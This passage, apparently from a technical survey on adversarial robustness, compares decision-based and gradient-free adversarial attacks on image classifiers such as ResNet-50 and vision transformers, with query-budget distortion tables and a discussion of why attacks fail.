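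The clustering also concerns the height of the error at a fixed distortion limit. If the limit is large, many peaks are misclassified, and any of them counts as a success. A search for the smallest distortion has to compare distances to different parts of the boundary, and these distances can differ substantially between the directions of two peaks with equal error. Restart results for success rates therefore can't be applied to minimum distances.

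Many gradient attacks return the last point they reached, even if it has the original label and an earlier point was misclassified, so they can miss adversarial examples they had already found. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates failures like this, in how the attack carries out its search, from failures caused by the shape of the model's error. This problem affected the PGD code in four widely used libraries. The paper proposes checking the whole path, with an indicator that is 1 if the last point fails but an earlier one succeeded.

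An evaluator can often tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If a stalled label-only search makes progress again with ten times as many probes, noise was the problem. If more probes don't help but a smaller probe radius does, the gradient estimate was biased. If neither helps but a new starting point leads to an adversarial example closer to the original image, the search was in a poor local optimum. If a label-only search succeeds on images where a white-box gradient attack failed, the gradient attack missed adversarial examples, and restarting it shows whether a better starting point would have been enough.

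### Equal query budgets

Gradient-free searches often do better at first than attacks that estimate slopes from labels, but they usually don't stay ahead for long, even though the estimated slopes are so inaccurate. The table gives the average L2 distortions that Ma and colleagues measured in untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The last three attacks are gradient-free.

| Attack | Inception-v4: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | Vision transformer: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
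|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 86.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 75.4 | 20.6 | 11.6 | 37.8 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 49.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 42.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 42.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 26.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 62.0 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 40.4 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| SurFree | 51.7 | 22.8 | 13.8 | 28.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Triangle Attack | 27.2 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 10.1 |

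After 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack was well ahead on both networks, but it barely improved after that. By 10,000, Sign-OPT had overtaken all three gradient-free attacks without using a surrogate. Prior-OPT did much better still on Inception-v4, though it used surrogate information that the other attacks lacked. On the vision transformer, Prior-OPT with a single surrogate of a different design, ResNet-50, was slightly behind plain Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries.

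CGBA leads earlier and needs no surrogate. In Reza and colleagues' main untargeted tests on ResNet-50, its median distortion was 6.03 after 1,000 queries, 1.44 after 5,000 and 0.59 after 20,000, compared with 8.44, 2.65 and 0.97 for SurFree. Each attack used its own preferred set of smooth patterns, but CGBA also led in most tests where both used the same number of dimensions.

Gradient-free search compares better with gradient-based methods in targeted attacks, where the boundary tends to be more curved. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, (1+1)-CMA-ES averaged 15.6, ahead of Sign-OPT at 16.3, Prior-OPT with two surrogates at 18.0 and HopSkipJumpAttack at 19.5. On the vision transformer, it tied with Sign-OPT at 8.3. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that tests only the sign of the surrogate's estimate, did best on both networks with two surrogates, at 10.8 and 7.5. Curvature may partly explain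 why the gradient-based methods' lead shrinks, but targeted searches also start much farther away and depend more on the starting image. In untargeted attacks, DACES, the population search described earlier, beat HopSkipJumpAttack on average on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100.

Gradient-free attacks have the clearest advantage when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 97.5% for their own sign-flipping attack and 93.5% for ADBA. TtBA and HopSkipJumpAttack, which both estimate normals, reached 32.5% and 20.5%. HopSkipJumpAttack's rate is suspiciously low. It was still only 21% with 5,000 queries, but Chen and colleagues had measured a median distortion of 0.017 with that many queries on the same type of network, so their attack met the 0.05 limit on at least half of their images. Liu and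 colleagues may have used settings meant for L2 attacks. TtBA's rate rose to 67.5% with 5,000 queries, which suggests its low rate at 1,000 was due more to slow progress than to getting stuck.

Liu and colleagues describe a difficulty for sign-flipping searches that they call "intrinsic gradient shattering". Among the 2% of pixel values where the gradient is largest, the gradient's sign changes after about one value in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. This causes the gain cancellation described earlier. Despite the name, this shattering is unrelated to missing derivatives or a rough boundary. A linear classifier whose weights alternate in sign would have the same problem, even though its boundary is flat.

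Newer attacks still estimate slopes, but in smaller spaces. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs CGBA's semicircular search on the short code produced for a picture by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. The attack turns the original and changed codes back into images and adds the difference between them to the original photograph, so errors in the rebuilding mostly cancel out. The paper reports changes six times smaller than the previous best in targeted attacks on ResNet-50.

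They also argue that using differences can double the number of dimensions the search can use. Their theorem proves only that this number is at most twice the length of the code. For any one photograph the original code is fixed, so the search can vary only the changed code and has no more dimensions than before. The search's advantage more likely comes from having few dimensions, all related to realistic changes. Running a gradient-free search such as SurFree in the same compressed space would show how much the estimated normal adds.
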